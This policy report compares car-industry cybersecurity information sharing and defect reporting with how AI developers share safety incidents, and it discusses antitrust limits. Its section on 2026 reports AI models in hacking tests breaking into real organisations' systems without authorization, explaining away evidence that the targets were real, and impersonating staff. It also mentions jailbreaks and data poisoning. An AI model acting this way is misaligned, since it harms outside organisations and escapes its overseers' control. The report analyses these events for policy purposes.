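Two automakers can reach different conclusions about whether the same chip creates a safety defect. If automaker A connects its modem to the brake controller and automaker B keeps its modem isolated, A may have a defect while B does not.

### Five working days

A manufacturer must report a defect within five working days of determining that it is related to safety, according to NHTSA's *Defect and Noncompliance Responsibility and Reports* (2020). If several automakers use the defective part, the supplier must report the part and each automaker must report its own vehicles. The supplier must also name every manufacturer that bought the part for new vehicles or equipment. In the telematics example, the supplier left those names out of its report to Auto-ISAC.

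The five days run from the company's determination, so a company can gain time by delaying it. The General Motors ignition switch recall shows how dangerous such a delay can be. In 2014 GM recalled about 2.19 million vehicles because the switch could slip out of position, cutting power and sometimes preventing the airbags from deploying. GM has said it knew of a problem with certain switches as early as 2001, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Policy Issues in the General Motors Vehicle Recall*. The Transportation Department's inspector general reported that more than 110 deaths and 220 injuries had been linked to the switches (Scovel, 2015).

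GM admitted in NHTSA's *Consent Order* that it had missed the five-day deadline, and it agreed to pay $35 million, then the maximum for a related series of violations. It also promised to hold meetings about possible recalls without waiting to find the precise cause or a remedy. The promise binds only GM, but it is a warning to any automaker that wants a software patch ready before deciding whether a flaw is dangerous.

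NHTSA's *Reporting of Information and Documents About Potential Defects* (2002) separately requires manufacturers to send the agency information about potential defects. This early warning system relies on data such as injury claims and complaints, and a flaw that nobody has exploited produces few of either.

### What an alert does to a company's legal position

A company's duty to tell the regulator depends on what it has learned, and the statute makes no exception for information from a competitor. In its final 2016 bulletin, NHTSA wrote that a manufacturer should promptly contact the agency if it discovers a safety defect "or is otherwise made aware" of one. An Auto-ISAC alert can make a manufacturer aware of a defect.

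The five days don't start when automaker D reads the alert about the modem chip, because D doesn't yet know whether its cars contain it. Once its supplier confirms that they do, D knows that its cars have the flaw. If D's engineers then find that an attacker could reach the brakes, D will struggle to argue that it has not found a safety defect. If the alert also explained the root cause, D can't wait for failures to prove that the defect exists.

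A defect report must include a chronology of the main events that led to the determination, with the dates on which the company received the relevant information. If D accepts its supplier's answer without testing the brakes and then recalls the cars two years later, the alert may belong in that chronology, and NHTSA would ask what D did in between. Membership is therefore a legal risk for a company that reads alerts and ignores them. An automaker outside Auto-ISAC could more plausibly say that it hadn't known.

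Companies might hope that the 2015 Act's limits on regulators protect them. In April 2016 R. A. Whitfield of Quality Control Systems Corporation asked NHTSA whether it could still take enforcement action over a defect reported to it as a cyber threat indicator. Hemmersbaugh (2016), in *16-002006 Cybersecurity Act of 2015*, replied that the agency would discuss the question in its response to comments on the draft bulletin. The final bulletin postponed responding to all the comments on cybersecurity.

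The Act's wording gives companies limited protection. It restricts enforcement against "lawful" activities, and concealing a known safety defect is not lawful. It also restricts only the use of the indicator, so NHTSA could presumably still act if it found the same flaw in its own laboratory. An automaker could reply that selling the car was lawful at the time, and that NHTSA can't order a recall based on the indicator alone. This question doesn't arise for an alert that stays inside Auto-ISAC, because the government never received it.

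### NHTSA as supporter, funder and enforcer

NHTSA helped the industry set up Auto-ISAC, and NHTSA leaders have spoken at the center's summit every year since 2016. The agency first issued voluntary cybersecurity guidance in 2016 and updated it in 2022. The updated version, *Cybersecurity Best Practices for the Safety of Modern Vehicles*, recommends that companies report all incidents, exploits and vulnerabilities to Auto-ISAC as soon as possible, even if they are not members. It also recommends that members help look for countermeasures when a flaw does not affect their own systems, and that companies report incidents to CISA, the US cybersecurity agency.

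The same guidance confirms that NHTSA does not take part in the exchange. But the agency was careful not to weaken the duty to report defects. Some commenters wanted it to define terms such as "end-of-life". NHTSA declined, partly because a definition might seem to limit a manufacturer's responsibility to notify the agency.

According to Carlson's *Auto-ISAC Cybersecurity Summit Remarks*, NHTSA's training grant, a cooperative agreement that ended in 2023, produced an online course in vehicle cybersecurity fundamentals and an advanced in-person course.

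NHTSA has rarely found a cybersecurity flaw serious enough for a recall. Its deputy administrator, Shulman, said in *Auto-ISAC Keynote* in October 2024 that the agency had closely assessed more than 75 vehicle cybersecurity incidents and vulnerabilities over about ten years, two of which had led to recalls. The first was the Jeep recall of 2015. The second, in September 2024, covered 140,000 aftermarket devices that log data in heavy vehicles. NHTSA's laboratory confirmed that an outsider could reprogram the device and possibly send false messages on the vehicle's internal network.

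These roles can conflict. The invitation to report vulnerabilities to NHTSA came from Simshauser, its top lawyer, and the agency can order recalls, so a member's lawyer would probably want to read any report before an engineer sent it.

### UN Regulation 155 and the US incident rule

UN Regulation 155 applies in the European Union, Japan and other places that have adopted it, but not in the United States. To get a new type of vehicle approved, an automaker must have a cybersecurity management system, with processes for monitoring attacks, threats and vulnerabilities once the cars are on the road. At least once a year, the automaker must report the results to the approval authority or the technical service that does the authority's testing. The report must cover new attacks and confirm that the cars' protections still work. If the reporting or the response is inadequate, the authority can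 withdraw the certificate for the management system, which the automaker needs for new approvals.

An automaker must send this report even if it found no safety defect that year. The authority therefore learns about flaws and attacks that would never lead to a recall in the United States. But a yearly report is far too slow to serve as a warning, so the regulation complements exchanges like Auto-ISAC's more than it replaces them.

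The United States is preparing to require faster reporting of cyber incidents. The 2015 Act does not require companies to report incidents or ransom payments, and Congress passed the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 partly to fill that gap, according to JD Supra's *On the Sixth Day of Data*. Once CISA issues the final rule, companies will have to notify it within 72 hours of discovering a serious incident and within 24 hours of paying a ransom. The proposed rule would cover an estimated 316,244 organizations in 16 sectors, according to PwC's *Cyber reporting for critical infrastructure*. These would probably include large automakers, because critical manufacturing is one of the sectors.

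CISA first planned to publish the rule in October 2025, then moved the date to May 2026 (Davis Wright Tremaine, *CISA Delays Cyber Incident Reporting Rules Until May 2026*, 2025). A funding lapse then forced the agency to cancel public meetings planned for March and April (Davis Wright Tremaine, *CISA Seeks Additional Feedback on Cybersecurity Reporting Rules*, 2026). CISA held the meetings in June, but the rule was still not final on 4 September 2026 (Fein, Skeath and Leslie, *CISA Town Halls Signal Key Cyber Rule Changes Ahead*, 2026).

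| Channel | What a company reports | When | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auto-ISAC | Whatever it chooses | Whenever it chooses | Other members, within the limits of the sharing label |
| NHTSA defect report | Safety defects in vehicles or parts that have left its control | Within five working days of its determination | NHTSA and the public |
| UN Regulation 155 | Results of monitoring, including new attacks | At least once a year | The approval authority or its technical service |
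| US incident rule (not final) | Serious incidents and ransom payments | Within 72 hours, or 24 hours for a ransom | CISA |

The incident rule would cover a ransomware attack that stops a factory, but not a flaw like the Jeep's, which researchers found before any criminal is known to have used it.

### Does private sharing delay rules and warnings?

A critic of Auto-ISAC could argue that confidential sharing lets an industry put off regulation. If carmakers appear to be dealing with a problem together, officials have less reason to write rules. The federal policy of 1998 supports this argument, since it reserved regulation for a material failure of the market. A 2016 public service announcement on car hacking did not ask the industry to take precautions and pointed to the industry's new sharing center, according to Crowell & Moring's *NHTSA Addresses Hacking and Cybersecurity*. Ten years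 later, NHTSA's cybersecurity guidance was still voluntary.

This sequence fits the argument but doesn't prove it. NHTSA says it traditionally sets standards only after a technology has been developed and proven, so it might have moved just as slowly without Auto-ISAC. Regulation 155 is evidence against the argument, because many of the companies it binds belong to Auto-ISAC and their membership did not prevent the rule.

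The critic could also say that private sharing delays warnings to the public. About 80 companies may know of a flaw that drivers don't know about. Outside researchers gave the warning in both US cybersecurity recalls, although Auto-ISAC had been operating for more than eight years by the time of the second. Members may repair flaws before they become dangerous, or they may keep some dangerous ones to themselves. NHTSA can't easily tell which, because it doesn't see the reports.

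The GM case is stronger evidence that failing to disclose a defect can kill people, but GM's failure did not depend on a sharing center. Mandatory reports also protect drivers only if the regulator acts on them. The Center for Auto Safety, a consumer group, found that NHTSA's investigators twice failed to open a defect investigation as crashes accumulated in their data.

### Would companies talk if NHTSA were listening?

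Auto-ISAC's defenders can answer that companies speak candidly only when the regulator cannot see what they say. Suppose one of D's engineers suspects that the modem flaw could affect the brakes and wants to ask other members whether they have tested for this. If NHTSA could read the question, it might later treat that day as the day D learned of a safety defect. D's lawyers would tell the engineer to finish the tests first, and the other automakers would lose weeks they could have spent checking their own cars.

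The evidence for this is mostly indirect. Carlson acknowledged that there may be "commercial reasons for secrecy" and that working with rivals doesn't come naturally. NHTSA helped create the exchange but is willing to stay outside it, which suggests that it at least partly accepts the argument. GM's consent order required the company to encourage employees to discuss defects and to disavow training statements that diluted "the safety message". This hints that employees may write less frankly when they expect regulators or courts to read their words. But nobody appears to have compared what carmakers tell each other with and without a regulator present.

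Europe is the closest thing to a test of whether a duty to report discourages private sharing. Automakers there have had to report to approval authorities under Regulation 155 since 2022, the year Auto-ISAC opened its European office, and the European branch has kept growing. The duty evidently doesn't stop companies from joining an exchange, but it may make them more guarded once they have joined, which membership figures don't measure.

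The need for candor is a good reason to keep NHTSA out of early, uncertain discussions, but not to withhold a confirmed safety defect, which US law does not allow anyway. The difficult period is between a company's first suspicion of a flaw and its decision about whether the flaw affects safety, when it has the most to learn from its rivals and the most to gain by not deciding. Auto-ISAC could shorten this period without passing anything to the government by using each severe alert to tell recipients to check their own vehicles and record when they made that decision. It does not appear to have published any such rule.

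## What AI developers already tell each other about incidents

Auto-ISAC's members mostly warn each other about people who might attack cars or car companies, but AI developers also have to watch what their own models do. In 2026, models from several developers broke into other organizations' computers during security tests, although no one had asked them to. The developers already had an agreement for sharing safety information, but they had not designed it mainly for such events.

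### What counts as an AI safety incident

An AI safety incident is an event in which an AI system caused, or nearly caused, serious harm through misuse, failure or unauthorized action. Misuse is when a person uses the system to do harm, failure is when the system does its task badly, and unauthorized action is when it does something nobody permitted.

A cyberattack on a developer differs from an AI safety incident because it can happen without the AI doing anything. For example, criminals might copy a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). That theft leads to an AI safety incident if they then use the model to cause serious harm, or nearly do.

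A model vulnerability, like the open port on the Jeep's radio, is not in itself an incident. The best-known kind of vulnerability is a jailbreak, a prompt that gets a model to ignore its safety rules.

A dangerous-capability finding is a test result showing that a model could do something harmful, such as help a person make a biological weapon. An incident is something harmful that has actually happened. The same test can produce both. For example, if a model breaks into a fictional company's network inside a sealed test, the developer has a finding, and if the model then gets out of the test and breaks into a real company, the developer also has an incident.

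A near miss is an incident that almost caused serious harm. ABC News' *A timeline of developments in AI safety* (2026) includes two possible examples. In May and June, AI agents (models that carry out tasks by themselves) made crude attempts to hack the website of Library and Archives Canada, and apparently failed. In July, an Anthropic model sent a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website, which marked it as spam. Developers could disagree about whether either event came close enough to serious harm to count as a near miss.

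### The Frontier Model Forum's agreement

The main channel between rival developers is the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft founded in 2023. Amazon and Meta joined later. The Forum's executive director listed these six companies as members in testimony to a congressional subcommittee in June 2026 (Meserole, 2026). The six do not include Elon Musk's xAI or the Chinese developer DeepSeek.

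In March 2025 all the members signed a voluntary agreement to share information about frontier AI, meaning the most advanced models. According to Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*, it covers:

- vulnerabilities and other exploitable flaws in the models, such as jailbreaks or data poisoning (tampering with the data a model learns from)
- threats, meaning attempts to gain unauthorized access to a model or manipulate it, including the people behind them and cyber threat indicators
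- "capabilities of concern", such as the ability to help with weapons of mass destruction, carry out cyberattacks or act autonomously

The agreement also limits what a recipient may do with the information. Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists nine permitted uses, all related to safety or security, such as improving a model's safeguards, designing evaluations and preparing incident response plans. Auto-ISAC's public rules contain no such limit, so on paper the AI developers are better protected against recipients using safety reports for commercial purposes.

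In February 2026, the Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* reported that members had used the agreement to exchange security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. They had also used the exchange to write guidance and build test datasets for "dual-use" prompts, which could help either a legitimate researcher or an attacker. By the Forum's own assessment, this led to concrete improvements at member companies. The Forum does not appear to have published how many reports were shared or which companies sent them, so, as with Auto-ISAC, outsiders can't tell whether all the members contribute or only one or two.

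By April 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were also using the Forum to detect "adversarial distillation", according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google unite to combat AI model copying in China*. Distillation means training a new model on the answers of an existing one, and the companies suspected Chinese competitors of copying their models this way without permission. OpenAI confirmed that it was taking part, while the others declined to comment. The companies have a security reason to cooperate, because a copied model may lack the original's safety limits, and a commercial one, because cheaper copies could take their customers.

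The published categories fit flaws better than incidents. Suppose a developer discovers that a contractor left a test environment connected to the internet and that its model used the connection to enter a real company's systems. What the model did may reveal a capability of concern. But the contractor's mistake is neither a flaw in a model nor an attack on one, even though it is what rivals using the same contractor most urgently need to hear about. The agreement's full text does not appear to be public, and its lawyers may read the categories more broadly. The Forum thinks voluntary sharing suits near misses and other early warnings better than formal reporting does.

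In February 2026 the Frontier Model Forum planned a trial that would let companies outside the Forum share information too, starting with other frontier developers. It was still working on this in May. The Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* lists no later update, so the exchange may still have been limited to the six members in December.

### Two organizations called AI-ISAC

The US government proposed an AI Information Sharing and Analysis Center (AI-ISAC) in its AI Action Plan of July 2025. The Department of Homeland Security was to set it up with the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the White House's cyber director. The center would promote sharing of "AI-security threat information and intelligence" across critical infrastructure, according to the plan as quoted by Cybersecurity Dive. It would be the first ISAC for a technology rather than a sector.

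Progress has been slow. In February 2026 Nick Andersen, a senior CISA official, told reporters that a draft memo was still going through the government and that he knew of no launch date, according to Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says*. He said officials wanted to avoid duplicating what private companies already had. The government appears to have given no public update since, so it is unclear whether it was still pursuing the plan in December 2026.

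IT-ISAC, the information technology industry's center, opposes creating a separate one for AI. IT-ISAC's *Leverage Existing ISACs to Share AI Threat Information* argues that AI is one of many tools attackers use, and that nobody has set up a separate center for phishing or malware. Existing centers already discuss AI threats and know their own sectors. This is a good argument when a criminal uses AI to attack a bank, because the bank's defenders need much the same information as they would for any other attack. It is weaker when a model causes harm without an attacker, because the people who need to learn from that event work at other AI developers, and a center for banks or water utilities would not reach them.

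A private organization already uses the name AI-ISAC. It launched in October 2025 at the Kennedy Space Center in Florida and is headquartered at the International Association of Certified ISAOs (information sharing and analysis organizations, a broader category than ISACs). According to its launch announcement, *Artificial Intelligence Information Sharing & Analysis Center Launches, Kennedy Space Center* (2025), it offers threat intelligence, analysis and training to government, industry and researchers. The announcement names no AI developer as a member. This is evidently not the center in the government's plan, because Andersen was still waiting for a decision on that center more than three months after AI-ISAC launched.

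### Gold Eagle and the SAFE proposal

In July 2026 the White House announced Gold Eagle, a group to coordinate AI and cybersecurity. President Trump had ordered its creation in June. Officials were worried that AI models could now find software flaws faster than people could repair them, and that attackers would use the same models. Insurance Journal's *US to Launch AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says* (2026) explains that AI developers and providers of essential services, such as hospitals and energy networks, would tell each other about the flaws they find and avoid duplicating work.

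Gold Eagle collects reports of software flaws, checks them, removes duplicates and passes the confirmed ones to those who can fix them. The Treasury, CISA and the Pentagon manage the group, and joining is voluntary for companies, according to Mondaq's *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing*. The White House declined to name the companies involved, according to *White House launches AI cybersecurity clearinghouse* (Gold, 2026).

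Gold Eagle deals with flaws that AI finds in ordinary software, so it covers only part of an AI safety incident. If a model breaks into a hospital's network during a test through an unknown flaw in the hospital's software, Gold Eagle could help get the flaw fixed. But it doesn't appear to have a role in telling other developers why the model attacked a real hospital.

A proposal from August 2026 comes closer. Members of Nvidia's Open Secure AI Alliance, a group of more than 120 technology organizations, published plans for a Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE). Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing* describes a draft under which companies would confidentially report AI security incidents and near misses, promptly tell any organization affected, and analyze the causes together without assigning blame. No single vendor could control the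 findings. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs told the magazine that ordinary vulnerability reporting doesn't suit AI agents, because there may be no patch to issue when a model uses access it shouldn't have.

| Channel | What it covers | Who takes part | Latest known position by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum agreement | Flaws in models, threats to models, dangerous capabilities | Six developers | In use; expansion planned |
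| Government AI-ISAC | AI-related security threats | Undecided | Draft memo in February; no known launch |
| Private AI-ISAC | AI threats and defenses | No developer named at launch | Launched in October 2025 |
| Gold Eagle | Software flaws found by AI | AI developers and infrastructure companies, by choice | Announced in July and starting work |
| SAFE | AI security incidents and near misses | Open to all kinds of AI developer | Draft proposal; no known launch |

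On 12 November a US task force on AI considered how to encourage banks, energy companies and emergency services to report attacks that use AI, according to EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (2026), which cites Reuters. These reports would come from the victims of attacks, and developers would learn little from them about their rivals' testing accidents.

### What developers must tell governments

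California, New York and the European Union have each passed a law requiring developers of the most advanced models to report certain incidents to an authority.

Under California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, a developer must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, which may be the police, within 24 hours. The definition is narrow. It covers deaths or injuries that result from a stolen model or from loss of control over one, and harm from a catastrophic risk. It also covers a model deceiving its developer to escape its controls, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially raises catastrophic risk.

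New York's RAISE Act will require developers to report safety incidents within 72 hours to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

Under the EU's AI Act, developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" must report serious incidents without undue delay to the European Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities. Serious incidents include deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, and serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. A voluntary code of practice suggests deadlines of two to 15 days, depending on the harm.

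| Law | Who receives the report | Deadline | Do rivals see it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk | No, only an anonymized yearly summary from 2027 |
| New York (from January 2027) | Office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours | The law does not send it to them |
| European Union | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Without undue delay | The law does not send it to them |

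California exempts the reports from public records requests, and EU officials have to protect trade secrets. If three developers reported accidents with the same contractor, an official might notice the pattern while each developer knew only about its own case. The official could then warn the others, but none of these laws makes such warnings routine.

Many useful warnings would also never reach the authorities. The 2026 testing incidents injured nobody, as far as is publicly known, and fell far below California's threshold for a catastrophe, which is more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over a billion dollars in damage, so the state's law probably did not require a report on them. The European definition is broader, but a lawyer could still argue that a brief intrusion did no "serious" harm to property. The Forum defends fairly narrow definitions, arguing that officials might miss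 the serious cases among too many minor ones. It also warns that companies will share less with each other if sharing triggers a duty to report, the same concern that keeps NHTSA out of Auto-ISAC's exchange.

### How models reached real organizations in 2026

Before releasing a new model, developers test whether it can hack, so that they know what safeguards it needs. In a common exercise, the model has to find a piece of information hidden in a fictional company's network. Several developers hired the same outside company, Irregular, to build or run such tests. The networks should have been closed off from the internet, but some were connected to it, and the models entered the systems of real organizations.

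| Developer and model | When it happened | When the developer found out | When the public found out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | January 2026 | August | September |
| Anthropic: Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Mythos 5 and an internal research model | April at the earliest | 23–24 July | 30 July |
| Google: Gemini | May | Late July | 18 September |
| Meta: Muse Spark | Not public | Apparently late July | 5 August |

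On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for AI models and data. The disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). Anthropic began the search and stopped all its cybersecurity tests on 23 July, and by the next day it had found three incidents among 141,006 test runs. On 27 July it notified Irregular and the three affected organizations. The two organizations it managed to reach had not noticed anything. In one incident the model got into a database of real records, and in another it affected 15 outside systems.

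The first search missed an incident, which Anthropic found in August while collecting records for METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI models and had agreed to investigate. The company then scanned about 481 million records and found no other case as serious as these four.

Google learned of its incidents from Irregular. Gemini had entered three companies' systems in May, but Google told the public only after questions from the *Wall Street Journal*, according to The Tribune's *Google’s Gemini breaks out of test environment to hack three external firms*. By then it had known for about seven weeks. Google said disclosure wasn't warranted because the model had done no damage and had stopped once it recognized that the companies were real. It compared the event to a bug bounty, in which a company pays outsiders who find flaws in its systems. The comparison is weak because a bounty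 invites people to look for flaws, and these three companies had made no such invitation. The event was at least a near miss, since Gemini entered the systems without permission and is only known to have stopped because it recognized the mistake.

Meta confirmed its incident on 5 August, a few hours after the news site The Information reported it, according to The Straits Times' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing*. *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (Gold, 2026) reports that Irregular had told Meta about the incident and that Meta promised a full account after investigating.

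### Which tests involved Irregular

All four Anthropic incidents, Google's three and Meta's one came from Irregular's tests. Anthropic named Irregular in July and said in September that the same partner had built the test in the fourth case. Irregular has said the Google and Meta incidents came from the same problem as Anthropic's.

OpenAI's case is less clear. The Business Times' *Google joins OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta in disclosing AI hacks* includes OpenAI among the developers whose models breached real systems in Irregular's tests. But in the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI's models broke out of a closed environment, whereas the other developers' models used a connection that was already open. The newspaper may have meant another incident, or it may have grouped together events that only looked alike.

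Other testers have had similar trouble, which replacing one contractor would not have prevented. The UK government's AI Security Institute reported harmful activity by OpenAI and Anthropic models in its own tests. *AI agents attempted exploits on our website*, by the research organization Epoch AI, reports that in October, agents in a test involving Trajectory Labs probed Epoch AI's website and impersonated its staff, but accessed no private data.

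The companies also disagree about who made the mistake. Meta blamed a misconfiguration by Irregular, while Anthropic described a misunderstanding between itself and Irregular and said both should have checked the connection. *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026) cites a person familiar with the matter who said the developers and Irregular had not fully agreed on procedures and safeguards. The cause matters to other developers because correcting the setting is enough if Irregular merely chose the wrong one, but any developer that uses an outside tester could have the same problem if neither side knew whose job it was to check.

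### Did any developer warn its rivals first?

There appears to be no public evidence that Anthropic, Google or Meta warned competing developers before going public. Anthropic did urge other developers to search their own records, but it did so in its public announcement of 30 July.

A private warning may still have gone out through the Forum, since all three companies belong to it. The Forum had already helped members notify researchers at other companies about jailbreaks Anthropic had published and about OpenAI's threat reports. Its exchange is confidential, so outsiders would probably not know if the Forum had done the same in July.

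The known warning to Google and Meta came from Irregular, which says it told all the relevant developers in late July. Anthropic says that neither it nor Irregular knew about the open connection until Anthropic's own review, and that it told Irregular on 27 July. Irregular probably then checked its work for other customers and informed them. If it did so before 30 July, Google and Meta heard before the public did, but the exact dates are not public. In the invented example of the telematics unit, the supplier likewise warned automakers A, B and C directly. Such warnings reach only the contractor's customers, so a developer with a similar arrangement with another contractor had to wait for Anthropic's announcement.

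The first known incident happened in January, and nobody noticed it for about seven months, so no exchange could have passed on a warning sooner. If Anthropic had noticed it at once and told Irregular, they might have closed the connection before the incidents of April and May. Better monitoring of the tests would have helped more than a faster way to send reports.

An early report can also be wrong about the cause. In July Anthropic thought its incidents were closer to operational failures than to a fault in the models, because the models had said they believed they were in a simulation. After further experiments, it concluded in September that the models had explained away evidence that the systems were real and had been reckless in pursuing the task. When it recreated part of one incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, and two newer models did so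 about 30 percent of the time. A developer that read only the July account might have checked its internet connections but not changed how it trained its models.

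## Which parts of the model suit AI safety incidents

If developers had a center like Auto-ISAC, one that found a contractor's mistake could have warned the contractor's other customers without first telling the public. The argument for such a center has four premises:

- What goes wrong at one developer is likely to go wrong at others, or to hurt them.
- The information developers would exchange is technical.
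- Giving it to rivals does not weaken competition.
- A developer gains by reporting, and not only by reading what others report.

### The four premises applied to AI developers

Developers face many of the same attackers and hire some of the same testers. A criminal whose account OpenAI closes can open one with Google. Researchers at one company may also find risks that affect other companies' models, according to Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*, an article by people who helped develop a bill on the subject. Weak security at one developer can also hurt its rivals more than it would among carmakers. A badly protected Ford doesn't make a Toyota easier to hack, but one AI developer's weak checks can undo the others' strict ones, because a company that wants to copy a leading US model needs access to only one of several similar models.

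The premise that rivals share the same flaws is weaker for behavior that comes from a developer's own training methods. If one company's training makes a model reckless, a rival that trains differently may not have the problem. The rival can still test for it, much as an automaker can check its own cars after hearing about a flaw in a competitor's radio.

Most of the information is technical, but AI developers compete on technical information. A flaw in a modem reveals almost nothing about how well next year's car will drive, whereas an account of what a model did during an attack shows how capable it is. The developer may also have to describe the model's training to explain why it acted that way. *The “Safety” Cartel*, a commentary by aicentral, objects more generally that developers cooperate on safety in the same areas where they compete.

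Whether an exchange of information weakens competition therefore depends on what the companies share. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* compares sharing reports of incidents, malicious uses and model vulnerabilities to ordinary cybersecurity sharing. It places discussions of capabilities, release timing, training investment and the pace of innovation closer to the limit of what antitrust law allows.

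Developers also gain more from reporting some incidents than others. A developer that reports suspicious accounts may learn that a rival has seen the same group, and together they can see more of what it is doing. That direct benefit gives a company a reason to report even if it doubts that the others will, as in the two-automaker game. A developer that has already closed an open connection in a test network gains much less from telling rivals, and risks an embarrassing leak.

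### Signs of a misuse campaign

Suppose a developer notices that forty new accounts, all paid for with the same card, are asking its model for parts of a program that steals passwords. Rivals could look for the same network addresses and pattern of requests, and compare hashed prompts. Hashing turns a prompt into a code, so another company can check whether it has received the identical prompt without the developer revealing the text. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, has suggested sharing this kind of data to combat distillation, according to Just Security.

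Such data resembles the threat signatures that the antitrust agencies discussed in 2014, so a court would probably uphold the exchange under the rule of reason. The data becomes competitively sensitive if the accounts belong to a real business and the report reveals what that business buys and how much it spends. After receiving a report, each developer can decide for itself whether to close the accounts, but an agreement among developers not to serve the customer would be a boycott.

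OpenAI, Anthropic and Google already share signs of distillation through the Frontier Model Forum, but cautiously. Chris Meserole, the Forum's executive director, testified that members had taken "a fairly conservative approach" even to discussing how to identify distillation. According to Just Security, he added that, because of antitrust concerns, they had not discussed how to counter it.

The lawyers have some reason to treat identifying a campaign differently from countering it. Identifying one requires facts, but countering it could involve a joint decision, such as limiting new models to trusted customers for the first few months. Just Security acknowledges that this could resemble an agreement to restrict output, which might be illegal per se. Still, it seems overcautious to also avoid conversations in which one developer describes a technical filter that the others are free to adopt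 or ignore.

### A method that defeats safeguards

A new jailbreak, like instructions for breaking into a car radio, is highly confidential but not competitively sensitive. Rival AI developers can try it on their own models and strengthen their safeguards if it works.

The sender should be more careful when describing its own safeguards. The computing power a filter uses per request is cost information, and the share of legitimate requests it blocks by mistake is a measure of quality. Suppose strict filters annoy customers, and the developers agree that none will block more than 2 percent of requests. No company would then lose customers for being too lax, and none could gain a reputation for being safer. This would resemble the German carmakers' agreement on AdBlue tank sizes.

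An agreement to keep the jailbreak secret for two weeks while everyone works on a repair would be easier to defend, as it was for the modem flaw. But some developers let anyone download their models' weights, and they can't repair the copies. Just Security notes that users can also cheaply undo the training that makes such a model refuse dangerous requests. A warning about a downloadable model can help other companies prepare for its misuse, but it won't lead to the equivalent of a recall.

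### A fault in a shared testing contractor

Suppose a developer discovers that a contractor's supposedly sealed test network has an internet connection. The contractor's other customers need to know the contractor's name, the faulty setting, when the connection was open, and how to search their own records. In the telematics example, the supplier left out its customers' names, but leaving out the contractor's name here would make the warning nearly useless.

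None of that is competitively sensitive, but the surrounding details can be. If the developer says that the contractor was testing its new model's hacking skills in March, rivals can guess that a launch is near. The developer can give the dates of the open connection without saying what was being tested, and it can leave out what it paid, which nobody else needs to know.

The warning should also include only what the developer observed. Anthropic and Meta gave different accounts of who was responsible for the 2026 incidents, and a contractor that loses customers because of a false accusation may sue.

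Each developer can lawfully decide on its own to leave the contractor, but agreeing to leave together would be a boycott. If developers also want all contractors to meet the same safety conditions, the low-risk way is to publish a checklist that each developer can adopt, change or ignore, as automakers can with Auto-ISAC's guides. Agreeing to hire only contractors that accept the whole list would be a joint purchasing decision.

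### A dangerous-capability result

Suppose tests before release show that a model can break into a power company's network without help. Rivals have good reason to want to know, because their next models may soon be able to do the same. But they would also learn from the report that a very capable model exists and is probably almost finished.

The result is much less sensitive after release, when rivals can test the model themselves. OpenAI and Anthropic ran a joint safety evaluation in 2025 but limited it to publicly released models, according to the International Center for Law & Economics, a think tank. It cites an analysis by the legal website Lawfare suggesting that antitrust concerns may discourage similar work on unreleased models. Lawfare sees greater legal uncertainty where collaboration requires access to such models and to proprietary safety research. Antitrust may not be the only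 obstacle, since few companies would want to give a competitor an unfinished product.

A developer can share most of the information that is useful for safety without revealing commercial details. It can describe the test, the early signs of a dangerous ability and the safeguards that worked, while leaving out the model's name, exact score and planned release date. Rivals would then know what to look for in their own models without learning when the new model is due.

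The companies could go further and agree not to release any model that scores above a certain level. That would be an agreement on output, even if they chose the level for good scientific reasons. It could also favor some companies over others. As aicentral points out, a company that helps set such a threshold influences whether and when a competitor's model reaches the market.

### A plan to delay a model

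A planned delay is competitively sensitive from the start, because a release date is a product plan. If Anthropic privately told Google that its next model would be three months late, Google could take longer over its own model. The effect on competition would be the same even if Anthropic only meant to explain a safety problem.

A developer can decide alone to wait and can tell the public, but agreeing with rivals that all will wait carries legal risk. According to Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*, plaintiffs or the government could describe such a commitment as an agreement between competitors to restrict output or slow innovation. The law firm says the 1993 law on cooperative research and production offers only partial protection. In 1969, the Justice Department alleged that carmakers had agreed not to install pollution controls before a common date.

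The best argument for letting developers agree to slow down is that they may be unable to do so separately. As Lawfare describes the problem, each may believe it is more careful than its competitors and conclude that it should keep going. All could then move faster than any of them thinks wise.

Just Security gives a more modest example. A 2026 executive order called for developers to voluntarily let the government review new models for 30 days before release. Several companies might allow more time, say 90 days, but only if their rivals did too. If they agreed to this, they would be delaying their products together, and a court might not accept public safety as a justification. The government could avoid the problem by setting one period for everyone, because companies that obey a rule have not made an agreement with each other. One antitrust expert consulted by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce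 also preferred regulation in advance to an exemption.

### What the 2015 Act covers when nobody attacks

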